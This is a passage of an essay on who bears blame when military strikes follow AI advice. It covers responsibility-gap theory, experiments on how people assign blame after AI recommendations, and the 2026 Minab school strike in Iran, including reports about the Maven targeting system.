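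It also helps to describe the failure narrowly. Thompson points out that it may be impossible to name anyone who caused all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but much easier to find out who neglected the usual safety precautions at the well. Similarly, investigators may struggle to say who was responsible for the burning of the clinic, but they can probably find out who received the test results on old records and did not send them to the brigades. The clerk may be innocent, because the record was accurate when she made it and she kept it for another purpose.

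### Three reviewers who trust each other

Adding more reviewers seems an obvious way to make strikes safer. Suppose three officers review every recommendation in turn, and each catches half of the wrong ones. If their oversights are independent of one another, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the wrong recommendations reach the commander. (If all three rely on the same outdated file, they may miss the same half, and the extra reviewers achieve nothing.)

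Now suppose each officer checks less carefully because two others are also checking, and catches only a tenth of the errors. Then 72.9% of the errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) get through. Out of 1,000 wrong recommendations, the commander receives 729 instead of 125, which raises the question of who is to blame for the extra 604.

| Careful reviewers | Wrong recommendations that get through, out of 1,000 |
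|---|---|
| 3 | 125 |
| 2 | 225 |
| 1 | 405 |
| 0 | 729 |

An officer who relaxes while both colleagues stay careful lets through another 100 errors. If all three relax, any one of them could have stopped 324 errors by being careful, though each may think her carelessness let through only 100.

We can't use these figures to divide the 604 errors among the officers. If we attribute to each officer the 324 errors she could have stopped by herself, the total is 972, which is too high. If we attribute to each the 100 she would have added had the others been careful, the total is 300, which is too low.

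The same difficulty arises with a single strike. Suppose all three careless officers let through the recommendation to strike the clinic, and that a careful officer catches everything a careless one would, and more. The chance of stopping the strike would have been about 44% if only one of them had been careful, and about 83% if all three had been. Each officer can therefore truthfully say that her own care would probably not have saved the patients, although care by all three probably would have.

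That is a poor excuse. *Being implicated*, an article on guilt and indignation over shared harms, describes a man trapped under a beam after an earthquake. Three passers-by hear his cries, and each ignores them because the site is dirty and the weather unpleasant. Lifting the beam would have taken two people, so no one person's indifference explains his death. Still, it seems fitting to be indignant with all of them over it. The reviewers have even less of an excuse, because any one of them could have stopped the strike alone.

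How much each reviewer is to blame depends partly on what she had reason to believe about her colleagues. She had some reason to rely on them if she had seen their careful notes on other targets, but none if she knew that nobody was reading the files. Whoever designed the procedure is also to blame if he could have predicted that reviewers would rely on one another instead of reading the files. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that when many people interact with a system, responsibility can become so diffuse that nobody feels morally engaged. The designer could have hidden each reviewer's decisions from the others and measured how many errors each reviewer caught.

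Three signatures may also mislead the commander. In the earlier figures, 40 of the 200 sites with old records were wrong. If the reviewers reject no genuine targets, careful reviewers leave 5 wrong sites among the 165 that remain, or 3%, while careless reviewers leave about 29 among 189, or 15%. The commander sees the same three signatures in both cases. If she has no reason to doubt them, the reviewers' carelessness partly excuses her, but it does not excuse her failure to call a patrol that could see the gate.

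### What follows from having the last word

The commander's power to refuse may not settle who is responsible. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) count a person as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, she had a way to prevent it whatever the others did. They define a responsibility gap as an outcome for which no single person is responsible.

One of their examples is the launch of American nuclear missiles. The president has to authorise the launch, and then two officers have to turn their keys at the same moment. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, because each could have stopped them. But suppose an enemy attacks and the president authorises nothing. He could not have guaranteed a launch, because either officer might have refused to turn the key. Neither officer could have launched the missiles without him, so by this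 definition nobody is responsible for the failure to retaliate.

Naumov and Tao contrast this with a dean who can make a decision herself or pass it to a committee of three that votes by secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee the result, but the dean could have decided either way before she handed the decision over, so she is responsible whatever the committee does. They call someone in her position a dictator, meaning only that at some point she can guarantee either outcome. They call a procedure an "elected dictatorship" if every possible course of events includes such a person.

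They prove that when everyone can see all the moves made so far, a procedure has no gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. One direction is easy to see, because anyone who could have guaranteed either outcome could have prevented the one that occurred. It is harder to prove that a procedure without gaps must have such a person.

The result changes when people lack information. Suppose Alice holds a long and a short straw with their ends hidden, and Bob picks one. If he draws the short straw, he could have avoided it by picking the other, but he had no way of knowing that. Naumov and Tao therefore hold a person responsible only if that person knew how to prevent the outcome. A procedure then has no responsibility gaps if there is always someone who, at some point, knows how to bring about either outcome. Some procedures without gaps don't meet this condition, but they must all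 have someone who is able to bring about either outcome and knows how to bring about at least one of them. Meeting this weaker condition does not guarantee that a procedure has no gaps.

Suppose a commander faces two similar buildings, a clinic and a command post, and cannot tell which is which. She can strike one or neither, and she hits the clinic. On Naumov and Tao's definition, she is responsible for its destruction because she knew she could prevent it by striking neither. But nobody on her side is responsible for the command post's survival, because she did not know which building to hit. If a reliable patrol had told her, she would have been responsible for the command post's survival too.

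A commander who can really refuse therefore cannot use the opacity of the advice to show that nobody was responsible for the patients' deaths. She also cannot escape responsibility by letting the model decide, because she is then like the dean who hands a decision to a committee. But the result does not show that she deserves blame. She could always have avoided hitting a clinic by never striking anything, but her soldiers might then have died. It also does not show that she alone is responsible, because each reviewer who could veto the strike could also have prevented it, just as each officer with a key could have prevented the launch.

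These theorems cover only decisions with two outcomes. Naumov and Tao give an example with three outcomes in which one person can block any one of them, so there is no responsibility gap, though nobody can guarantee any of them. A commander who can strike, hold fire or keep watching has three options, so even in theory an army may not need a single decision-maker to avoid gaps.

### Causing a harm one could not have prevented

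Naumov and Tao's definition excuses people too easily when the harm would have happened anyway. If a commander orders a strike that a general would have ordered had she refused, the commander could not have prevented it, so she is not responsible under their definition. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, avoids this by asking whether a person caused the outcome, which does not require that she could have prevented it. His definition is meant for AI systems but can also be applied to people.

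Beckers describes two assassins whose bullets pierce a victim's heart at the same moment. Neither could have saved the victim by holding fire, yet both are clearly responsible. To explain this, Beckers needs a test of causation that still works when several causes are present. *A Logical Study of Moral Responsibility* illustrates the basic idea with three firms that discharge a toxin into a river, where any two firms would have been enough to cause the harm. No firm could have prevented the harm by abstaining. But each firm was enough together with one other, and that other firm was not enough alone, so each caused the harm in the sense that it was a necessary part of a sufficient set of causes. Beckers uses a refined version of this test.

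He adds that, to be responsible, the person must believe she could have made the outcome less likely by acting differently or, failing that, could have made herself less likely to be its cause. A member of a firing squad who is certain that the other nine will shoot is responsible in the second way, and so is a commander who knows that the general is ready to order the strike himself. But reducing the chance of the harm comes first, so an officer cannot escape responsibility by choosing a more dangerous plan that makes someone else the more likely cause.

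Beckers also measures degrees of responsibility, mainly by how much a person thought she was raising the probability of the harm. If a reviewer believes her colleagues are careful, she thinks relaxing raises the chance of a wrong recommendation getting through by 10 percentage points, from 12.5% to 22.5%. If she knows they are careless, she thinks it raises the chance by 32.4 points, from 40.5% to 72.9%. She is therefore more responsible in the second case, which seems right.

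But the measure depends too much on what people believe. If a commander is certain that the model never mistakes a clinic for a command post, she thinks the strike carries no risk to patients. On Beckers's definition, she is then not responsible for their deaths, even if she became certain by ignoring every warning, so the definition cannot account for culpable ignorance. A better measure would use the probabilities she should have accepted given the evidence available to her, although, as the disputes about ignorance show, people will disagree about what those are.

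### Whether another person's fault reduces the commander's

If Levy and Savulescu (2023) are right, blaming the engineers or the general need not leave less responsibility for the commander. In *The Myth of Zero-Sum Responsibility*, they reject the common assumption that there is a fixed amount of responsibility for each harm. They compare two thieves who each break into a shop. One shop has no alarm. At the other, a disgruntled employee has switched the alarm off in the hope that someone will break in. The two thieves seem equally to blame, although one of them shares responsibility for the theft with the employee.

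The clinic case supports them. Suppose a careless clerk caused the error in the building's record in one version, and a disk fault that nobody could have prevented caused it in another. In both, the commander sees the same screen, has the same patrol within reach and makes the same decision. If the clerk's blame reduced hers, she would deserve more blame in the version with the disk fault simply because nobody else had done wrong, which is hard to believe.

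Other people's actions can affect how much blame the commander deserves, but only by changing her own situation. For example, her instructors might give her false assurances, or a general might penalize her for refusing. Simpson's claim that responsibility moves to the people who approved the system is therefore misleading. They may be to blame for approving it carelessly, but their blame does not reduce hers.

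Dividing responsibility into shares is more plausible when no single act was enough to cause the harm. If it took two missiles from two brigades to destroy a clinic, each commander seems to have caused only part of the destruction. But an officer who fires without checking makes an equally bad decision whether or not the walls are strong enough to need a second missile. She is therefore just as much to blame for firing, though she may have done less of the damage.

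Compensation, unlike blame, is usually a fixed sum. The town needs one new clinic, and anything the supplier pays towards it reduces what the army has to pay. People may think of blame as something to be divided partly because compensation works this way.

Thompson writes that even after we have blamed everyone as far as we fairly can, the harm may be greater than all their faults put together. This is disturbing, but it is a gap in responsibility only if the total blame has to match the harm. Six small lapses can together kill forty people. When that happens, we should still ask whether the organisation was at fault for letting them combine.

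### The army as a body

Collective responsibility can mean that several individuals are each responsible, or that a group is responsible in its own right, as *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* points out. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that a random collection of people bears no responsibility beyond that of its members. The supplier's engineers, the clerk and the commander share no procedure for making decisions, so it would mean little to blame them as a group. An army is different because it has procedures for gathering information, adopting policies and carrying them out.

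Christian List and Philip Pettit are the best-known defenders of the view that such organised bodies can be agents. They argue that a group's decisions need not match what most of its members think. Suppose an army requires a panel of three officers to vote separately on whether a building is a command post and whether it is free of patients, and orders a strike if both majorities say yes:

| Officer | Command post? | Free of patients? | Would strike? |
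|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The procedure leads to a strike that two of the three officers oppose. Pettit thinks a group can be responsible when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, report this as the "problem of no hands" and think he draws the conclusion too quickly. Duijf and Van De Putte, in *The problem of no hands*, note that philosophers disagree about whether voting cases like this one are examples of the problem, partly because of disputes about untruthful votes. Officer B, for example, could have stopped the strike by falsely denying that the building was a command post. He could also have objected openly once he saw the result. If the rules prevented him from objecting, whoever wrote them bears some responsibility, so the example does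 not clearly show that only the panel is responsible.

Levy and Savulescu give a more practical reason to hold organisations responsible. Organisations can do things that none of their members could do alone, and can use knowledge that no single member has, as a laboratory does when its scientists cannot check each other's work. Organisations can also change their behaviour in response to reasons. On this view, they can meet both the control and the epistemic conditions for responsibility in ways that do not reduce to their members meeting them.

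The comparison with a laboratory is imperfect, because a laboratory combines its members' knowledge and the army in the clinic case failed to. The army's testers knew one fact and its clerk another, so it would be a stretch to say that the army knew the strike was dangerous. The claim that it should have known is easier to defend, because it controlled the means of combining these facts. Its failure to send the test results to the brigades resembles a benighting act, since it left the army ignorant when it fired.

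An army's members can understand a criticism of the army and act on it in the army's name. They can admit the failure, pay for the clinic and change the procedure, even after everyone who took part in the strike has retired. This is a reply to the objection that an army, like a machine in Sparrow's argument, cannot be responsible because it cannot suffer or feel guilt.

### Whether blaming the army lets individuals hide

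Blaming the army can still be a way to avoid asking what individuals did. Thompson accepts that organisations can be responsible in some way, but objects to holding only the organisation responsible. He argues that this treats all its members as equally blameworthy or excuses them all, whatever each of them did. Its members, including those who did nothing wrong, also suffer many of the consequences.

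Thompson illustrates the danger with the official commission on the September 11 attacks, which wrote, "Our aim has not been to assign individual blame." The commission blamed general faults such as a failure of imagination, and it reported that information had not been shared but did not name who had failed to share it. Thompson thinks this weakened its proposals, because nobody can redesign a job without knowing what the person in it decided and what else she could have done. Similarly, if an inquiry into the clinic blamed only "poor data practices", the army would not learn whether the testers never sent their results or the brigade never opened them.

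Leaders have a motive to keep their organisation badly informed if they cannot be blamed for what they did not know and the organisation cannot be blamed either. Pettit discusses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Ferries had sailed with open doors before, but communication within the company was so poor that prosecutors could not show that senior staff knew, which helped the defence when those staff were charged with manslaughter. Holding the army responsible as well removes some of its leaders' motive to keep it badly informed, and investigators can still ask who allowed communication to become so poor.

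Thompson proposes making particular people responsible for the design of the organisation. After a failure, an independent inquiry should separate individual mistakes from structural defects. The organisation should then appoint overseers to watch for such defects and correct them or recommend changes. He admits it is ironic to solve a problem of many hands by adding more hands, but the overseers would have precisely defined duties, so everyone would know whom to blame if those duties were neglected.

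An army could appoint an officer to compare the model's errors with its databases, warn every brigade that might be affected, and suspend the model's use for certain kinds of target. She would need access to the supplier's test results and enough authority to overrule a general who wanted more strikes, or she would be another person who knew about the danger but could not stop it.

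## How people misjudge blame after AI advice

The people conducting an inquiry into the strike on the clinic would have to decide who was at fault, and psychologists can partly predict how they would misjudge it. Experiments on AI advice measure how responsible people feel for what they did and how much onlookers blame them. Neither measurement shows how much blame anyone deserves, because a commander may feel guilty about deaths she could not have prevented, and an angry public may blame an officer who did everything right.

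### How responsible people feel

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten short videos, the drone met a problem such as bad weather, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last video, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated their own responsibility for it.

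Nobody in any group could have prevented this crash, but people with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference. The appearance of a choice was enough to make people feel more responsible.

A commander who sees one recommended strike and a button to approve it resembles the participants who had only one action, so she may feel less responsible than if she had picked the target from a list. In the drone task, rejecting the only action achieved nothing, and participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. Refusing the strike, however, would have saved the patients. If the commander feels that the model made the decision, she is mistaken, and the feeling may also make her less likely to refuse.

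Giving an order through a computer may also weaken a commander's feeling of having acted. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) distinguishes an instinctive sense of having done something from the considered judgment that one did it. In its experiments, people had no instinctive sense of agency over the results of commands they gave to a computer. So a commander could know that she ordered a strike but not feel that it was her own act.

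Military life may have a similar effect without any AI. Researchers often ask people to estimate the time between their action and its effect, because the interval tends to seem shorter when people feel in control. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, civilians gave shorter estimates when they chose freely than when they followed orders. Junior cadets gave long estimates in both cases, which suggests they felt less in control even when they chose freely.

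There is less evidence about officers who receive advice from a machine. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then gave them an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which here meant sacrificing civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of these 30 changed again. The researchers recorded only the cadets' choices, so we can't tell whether the robot eased anyone's conscience. But the results give a judge no reason to assume that a machine sways officers much more than a human adviser does.

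Some people may involve a machine because it eases their conscience. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people dividing money with a stranger could bring in an AI, and those who did gave significantly less. Generous people were more likely than selfish people to involve it, so the lower gifts don't simply reflect selfish people choosing the AI. People who held the AI more responsible were also more likely to use it. A judge should therefore give little weight to a commander's statement that the decision didn't feel like hers, even if she is sincere.

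### Blame for following advice and for rejecting it

The best evidence on how onlookers judge people who follow AI advice comes from medicine. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,356. Each read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

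Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. These are the average ratings, where a higher number means a more reasonable decision:

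| Who judged | Standard dose, as the AI advised | Standard dose, against the AI's advice | Large dose, as the AI advised | Large dose, against the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American adults, replication | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The article prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip.)

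In 2020, Americans rated a doctor 1.22 points lower for giving a dose against the AI's advice than for giving the same dose on its advice, whichever dose it was. In the American replication, the difference was 0.42 points for both doses, about a third as large. Both times, people blamed doctors less for following the advice than for rejecting it. Among German adults, the AI's advice made little difference to the ratings if the doctor gave the large dose.

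Tobia and colleagues describe doctors who harmed a patient after rejecting correct AI advice. Onlookers judged these doctors more harshly than doctors who accepted wrong advice. The harsher judgment may be justified, because a reliable system's advice is evidence, and a doctor needs a reason to override it. Whether it is justified depends on how reliable the system was and what reasons the doctor had.

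The same habit could mislead someone judging a commander. If she approves the strike without checking anything, she may look reasonable because she agreed with an official system. Suppose instead that she rejects the recommendation because a patrol reports stretchers. The building turns out to be a command post, and its officers direct an attack that kills twenty of her soldiers. Many people would blame her for ignoring the model, although the patrol's report gave her a good reason to.

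Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, measured blame with real money. Participants could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a climate charity. Some first read advice from a person or from GPT-4, and others received no advice. A representative sample of 633 Americans could then spend up to 20 points of their own to punish each choice. They spent an average of 5.41 points on people who chose selfishly without advice, 4.34 on those who did so after being advised to be selfish, and 6.12 on those who did so after being advised to be generous.

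The evaluators punished people almost equally whether the adviser was a human or a machine. But they rated selfish people as more responsible if they had followed an AI than if they had followed a human, so a judgment about responsibility need not carry over into punishment. The evaluators also showed selfish decision-makers some leniency for having received bad advice, even though it had not deceived them and they knew exactly what they were taking from the charity. A commander whom the advice did deceive has a better claim to leniency, but a judge should check that the reason for granting it is the deception and not merely that the commander received advice.

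People also hold a driver less responsible when an AI helps. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, gave 746 people a story about a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car approaches. An AI assistant, which warned by voice or by shaking the steering wheel, was either on or off. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible for a crash when the assistant was on, and the assistant 47 points more responsible. They still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant.

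Another 194 people read about a warning device without AI. In the researchers' main test, whether the device was switched on made no statistically significant difference to how they rated the driver. But the driver's average rating still fell by 17 points when it was on, so the contrast between AI and an ordinary tool is less sharp than the test result suggests. Participants in both groups described the device as a tool, so apparently people can see an AI as just a tool and still blame its user less.

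### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, worries about the opposite error, in which people blame the nearest human for an automated system's failure although that person had little control over it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the human absorbs the blame and protects the system and the people behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers. The operator of the ship's gun that Simpson describes, who has five thousandths of a second for each target, would be a clear case. A commander with twenty minutes to decide and a patrol at the gate may deserve some of the blame she gets, so being blamed does not by itself put her in a crumple zone.

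Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, reported four experiments with 302, 602, 296 and 601 people. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had, for example, discriminated against loan applicants, but they weren't told which member was at fault. They gave the human member 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, whether they were judging somebody else or imagining themselves as that team member. The researchers attribute the difference to a belief that an AI has less autonomy than a person.

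Part of this shift may be reasonable, since people expect an employee to supervise a machine more closely than she would a colleague of equal rank. But the story gave no other reason to think that the human had made the mistake. Holding her more responsible only because her partner can't be responsible assumes a fixed amount of responsibility for each harm, which Levy and Savulescu reject. The experiments also used imagined offices, and the researchers had not preregistered them by publicly committing to their analysis beforehand.

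*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to blame that people first place on an AI system. Acting as jurors, 199 Americans divided fault among the victim, the company that ran the system, its user and the system itself. They divided it again after the researchers told them that an AI can't legally bear fault.

Three of the jurors began with the same division in a case about a leaked manuscript, then went different ways:

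| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| A third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

One juror moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. Another divided it among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third reduced the company's share and more than doubled the victim's, although nothing about the victim had changed.

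About 36% of the jurors blamed the AI in at least one case, which produced 97 judgments to follow up. In 71 of them, the company did not take on the AI's whole share, and the user, the victim or both ended up with more fault than before. If a proportional split of the AI's share is treated as neutral, only 26 of 95 judgments shifted blame onto the user or the victim. Some people's judgments therefore show the crumple zone effect, but it is far from universal.

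The shift of blame towards victims should worry anyone who investigates a strike. Investigators who can't blame the model might start asking why the clinic had so many aerials or why it posted a guard.

### The same decision after a good result and a bad one

People also judge the same decision as worse when it turns out badly, an error called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described medical decisions and gambles to students, who knew they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. The students still rated the thinking as better when the result was good. The first experiment had only 20 participants, each of whom judged both good and bad results. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people, each of whom saw only one kind of result, and found the bias again.

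Outcome bias leads people to judge wise decisions negatively when they end badly and unwise ones positively when they end well (Lewis and Simmons, 2020). Hindsight bias, a related error, makes a result seem more foreseeable than it was. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch asked people to look back on the 2012 London Olympics and found signs that the two biases operate independently. A judge who remembers that nobody could have foreseen the clinic may therefore still think less of the commander's decision because patients died.

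But a bad result is sometimes evidence of carelessness. In the invented figures for sites with old records, 20% of unchecked targets were wrong, and 2.6% of those that had passed an independent check. Suppose 100 commanders strike such sites without a check, and another 100 strike only after the target has passed one. About 20 of the careless commanders and 3 of the careful ones would hit the wrong building. If a judge knows only that a commander hit the wrong building, the odds are about 20 to 3 that she was careless.

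Once a reviewer knows from the radio log whether the commander called the patrol, he can learn nothing more about that from the result. Judging her more harshly because of the deaths would be outcome bias. The 80 of the 100 careless commanders who hit real command posts decided just as badly, but some of them may get medals.

A good result can also improve an AI adviser's reputation more than a bad one damages it. In the experiment by Longin and colleagues, participants rated the active assistant's responsibility 86 points higher when the driver avoided the crash than when the cars collided. The driver's rating hardly differed. If officers think the same way, they will credit the model with its successes and blame its failures on the people who used it. They will then overestimate its track record and trust it too much next time.

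### Too little blame or too much

These experiments conflict less than they seem to, because Longin and colleagues compared a driver who had an AI's help with one who didn't, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared a person with an AI partner to a person with a human partner. A commander who follows a model may therefore get less blame than if she had chosen the target alone, and more than if a captain had recommended it.

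Whether a commander gets too much or too little blame depends mainly on what she did. She will probably get too little if she approved a strike without checking the advice and it happened to hit a real command post, because people approve of both following official advice and succeeding. She is more likely to get too much if she made every check she could and the strike still burned a clinic. Excessive blame is also more likely for a commander who refused the advice for a good reason and turned out to be wrong, and for a junior officer whose superiors left her no real chance to refuse. A general rule to go easier or harder on people who use AI would not correct all these errors.

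Judgments of blame also depend on who makes them. German physicians rated the doctor's decision as more reasonable than German laypeople did in all four versions of the cancer case. The physicians may understand medicine better, or they may sympathise with a colleague, and officers who investigate other officers could be lenient for either reason. But in *Unreliable Protection* (2020), an experiment on weighing civilian harm against military gain, experts and officers responded well to the relevant facts and laypeople did not. A panel could include both officers and outsiders, and have each member write down a view before hearing the others.

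No one in these studies faced real deaths, and none of the onlookers was judging a commander who had acted on a language model's advice. The effects may be much larger or smaller after a real strike. But outcome bias has appeared in enough settings that investigators should expect it in themselves.

### Corrections for the judge

Good intentions do little to prevent these errors, because people don't notice they are making them. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, a few jurors changed their findings of fault after learning how the law would convert those findings into money. They tended to explain the change with a new argument about the facts and did not mention the money. A judge who merely promises to ignore the deaths may do much the same, so he needs a procedure to follow.

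An investigator should begin by assessing the decision on what was known at the time. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, explain that this is hard in war because officers decide quickly with imperfect information and investigators evaluate the decision afterwards. One remedy is for a clerk to prepare a file that stops at the moment of the order. It would contain the recommendation, the dates of the records, the state of the patrols and the time available, but not what the building turned out to be. Before learning the result, the panel would write down whether the commander had checked enough.

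The file has to include both what the commander knew and what she could have found out. Otherwise an officer who asked no questions would have the best defence, because her file would contain the least information. Suppose a patrol could see stretchers and she never called it. The file should include the fact that a patrol was in view of the gate and within radio range, but not the stretchers, because the panel has to judge, without knowing what she would have heard, whether she ought to have called.

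A panel that receives only one file will guess that something went wrong, so the clerk should mix it with files on strikes that ended well. For each strike, the panel should ask whether the commander did enough before she fired, given what she knew and could have learned. A random sample of 40 of the 200 invented strikes would contain about 20 that were carelessly approved, and about 16 of those would have hit a genuine command post. An army that examines only its disasters will miss those 16, and their commanders will go on approving strikes in the same way.

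To test for errors about the adviser, someone judging the commander can ask whether he would blame her as much if a captain with the same record of accuracy had given her the same advice. If not, he should be able to name a difference that matters, such as her being able to question the captain about what he saw. He can also ask whether he would have called it reasonable for her to refuse the same advice on the same evidence. If he would condemn her either way, he is probably reacting to the deaths. He also doesn't have to find somebody to take the model's share of the blame.

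Asking commanders how a decision felt is still useful for improving the system, but their answers don't show how much blame they deserve. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a work on civilian harm and military teams that include AI, proposes interview questions about a person's sense of agency, capability and responsibility at each point of a decision. If several officers say they stopped feeling responsible when the screen showed a single option, the army has reason to redesign that step.

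Once the panel has recorded its view of the decision, it should learn the result, which still affects what the commander and the army owe the families.

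## The Minab school strike judged step by step

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The case closely resembles that of the invented clinic, and in both the building's use had changed, but nobody has shown that a language model recommended the Minab strike. Everyone who judges this strike already knows how it ended, so outcome bias is a danger throughout.

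### The strike and the dead

The fullest public account is the Associated Press investigation *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. When bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, teachers in Minab phoned parents and asked them to fetch their children. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered two younger relatives a lift, but they were waiting for their own father, and ten minutes later the first father heard the explosions.

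The number of missiles that hit the school is uncertain. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three strikes in rapid succession, the second hitting a prayer room where the principal had gathered the pupils after the first. The AP could not verify the number.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Airwars identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* gives 182, probably from adding 14 adults to the 168 dead announced by Iranian state media, a figure most outlets treat as the total. The Airwars count is the most reliable because it is based on names.

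American forces almost certainly fired the missile. Fragments and video point to a Tomahawk, which only the United States is known to use in this war, and a preliminary American military inquiry reached the same conclusion, according to Just Security. President Trump blamed Iran in March, as ProPublica reported, and in June he still did not think it was the United States.

### How a school stayed on a target list

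The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, a fence went up between it and the base, the watchtowers came down, and the building gained three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies American commanders with target data, still listed it as part of the base in 2026. Officers at Central Command, the US command for the Middle East, reportedly produced the strike coordinates from that listing without checking it against current images.

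At least one analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. A US official gave the AP a similar account and added that the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school. Others reviewed the site several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

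The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the military used seven-year-old imagery. If so, the imagery probably already showed the fence, which was visible in satellite images from 2016, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. A newer image would then have helped only if somebody had looked at it and wondered what the fence was for.

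In the CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports the most serious allegation, that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab adds that analysts had been unable to update everything in time. All this rests on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has not confirmed it.

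Accounts differ on what the approvers thought they were hitting. One person told the Washington Post, in a report reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the building was listed as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. KSL, using CNN's reporting, describes a strike intended for a nearby Guard facility. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building itself was the intended point of impact. Most of these accounts are consistent if officers aimed at the school believing it was one of the base's buildings.

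The UN mission added that the US had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Officers can check a building that has been on a list for years without hurrying, but a tip about a person may leave them very little time.

Before the war, the Pentagon had also eliminated the positions of about 166 people hired under the previous administration to reduce civilian harm (Crootof 2026, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*). A former branch chief at one of the affected offices told the AP that the cuts ended its work on no-strike lists, which name protected sites such as schools and hospitals. But he also said that everyone knew the list was out of date while he still worked there. The cuts probably removed a chance to catch the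 error, which was already years old.

### What Maven may have done

The public evidence about AI's role in the strike is conflicting. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Maven Smart System recommended the school site as a target. It also quotes the retired general David Petraeus, who said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. The Pentagon has published nothing that would confirm his belief.

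Seven months earlier, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) had given a different account, citing former officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the base would have been on a list that human analysts had compiled over decades, and that the analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Officials also told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Some of these people belong to, or used to work for, the military that depends on Maven, so their statements are weaker evidence than Maven's records would be.

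Both accounts could be true. If Maven moved an entry that people had made years earlier up the queue for the first day, then the software recommended the school as a target, but humans made the original mistake. Just Security suggests that an AI tool may have "laundered" the old classification into the strike plan, making it look like the result of analysis that nobody had done.

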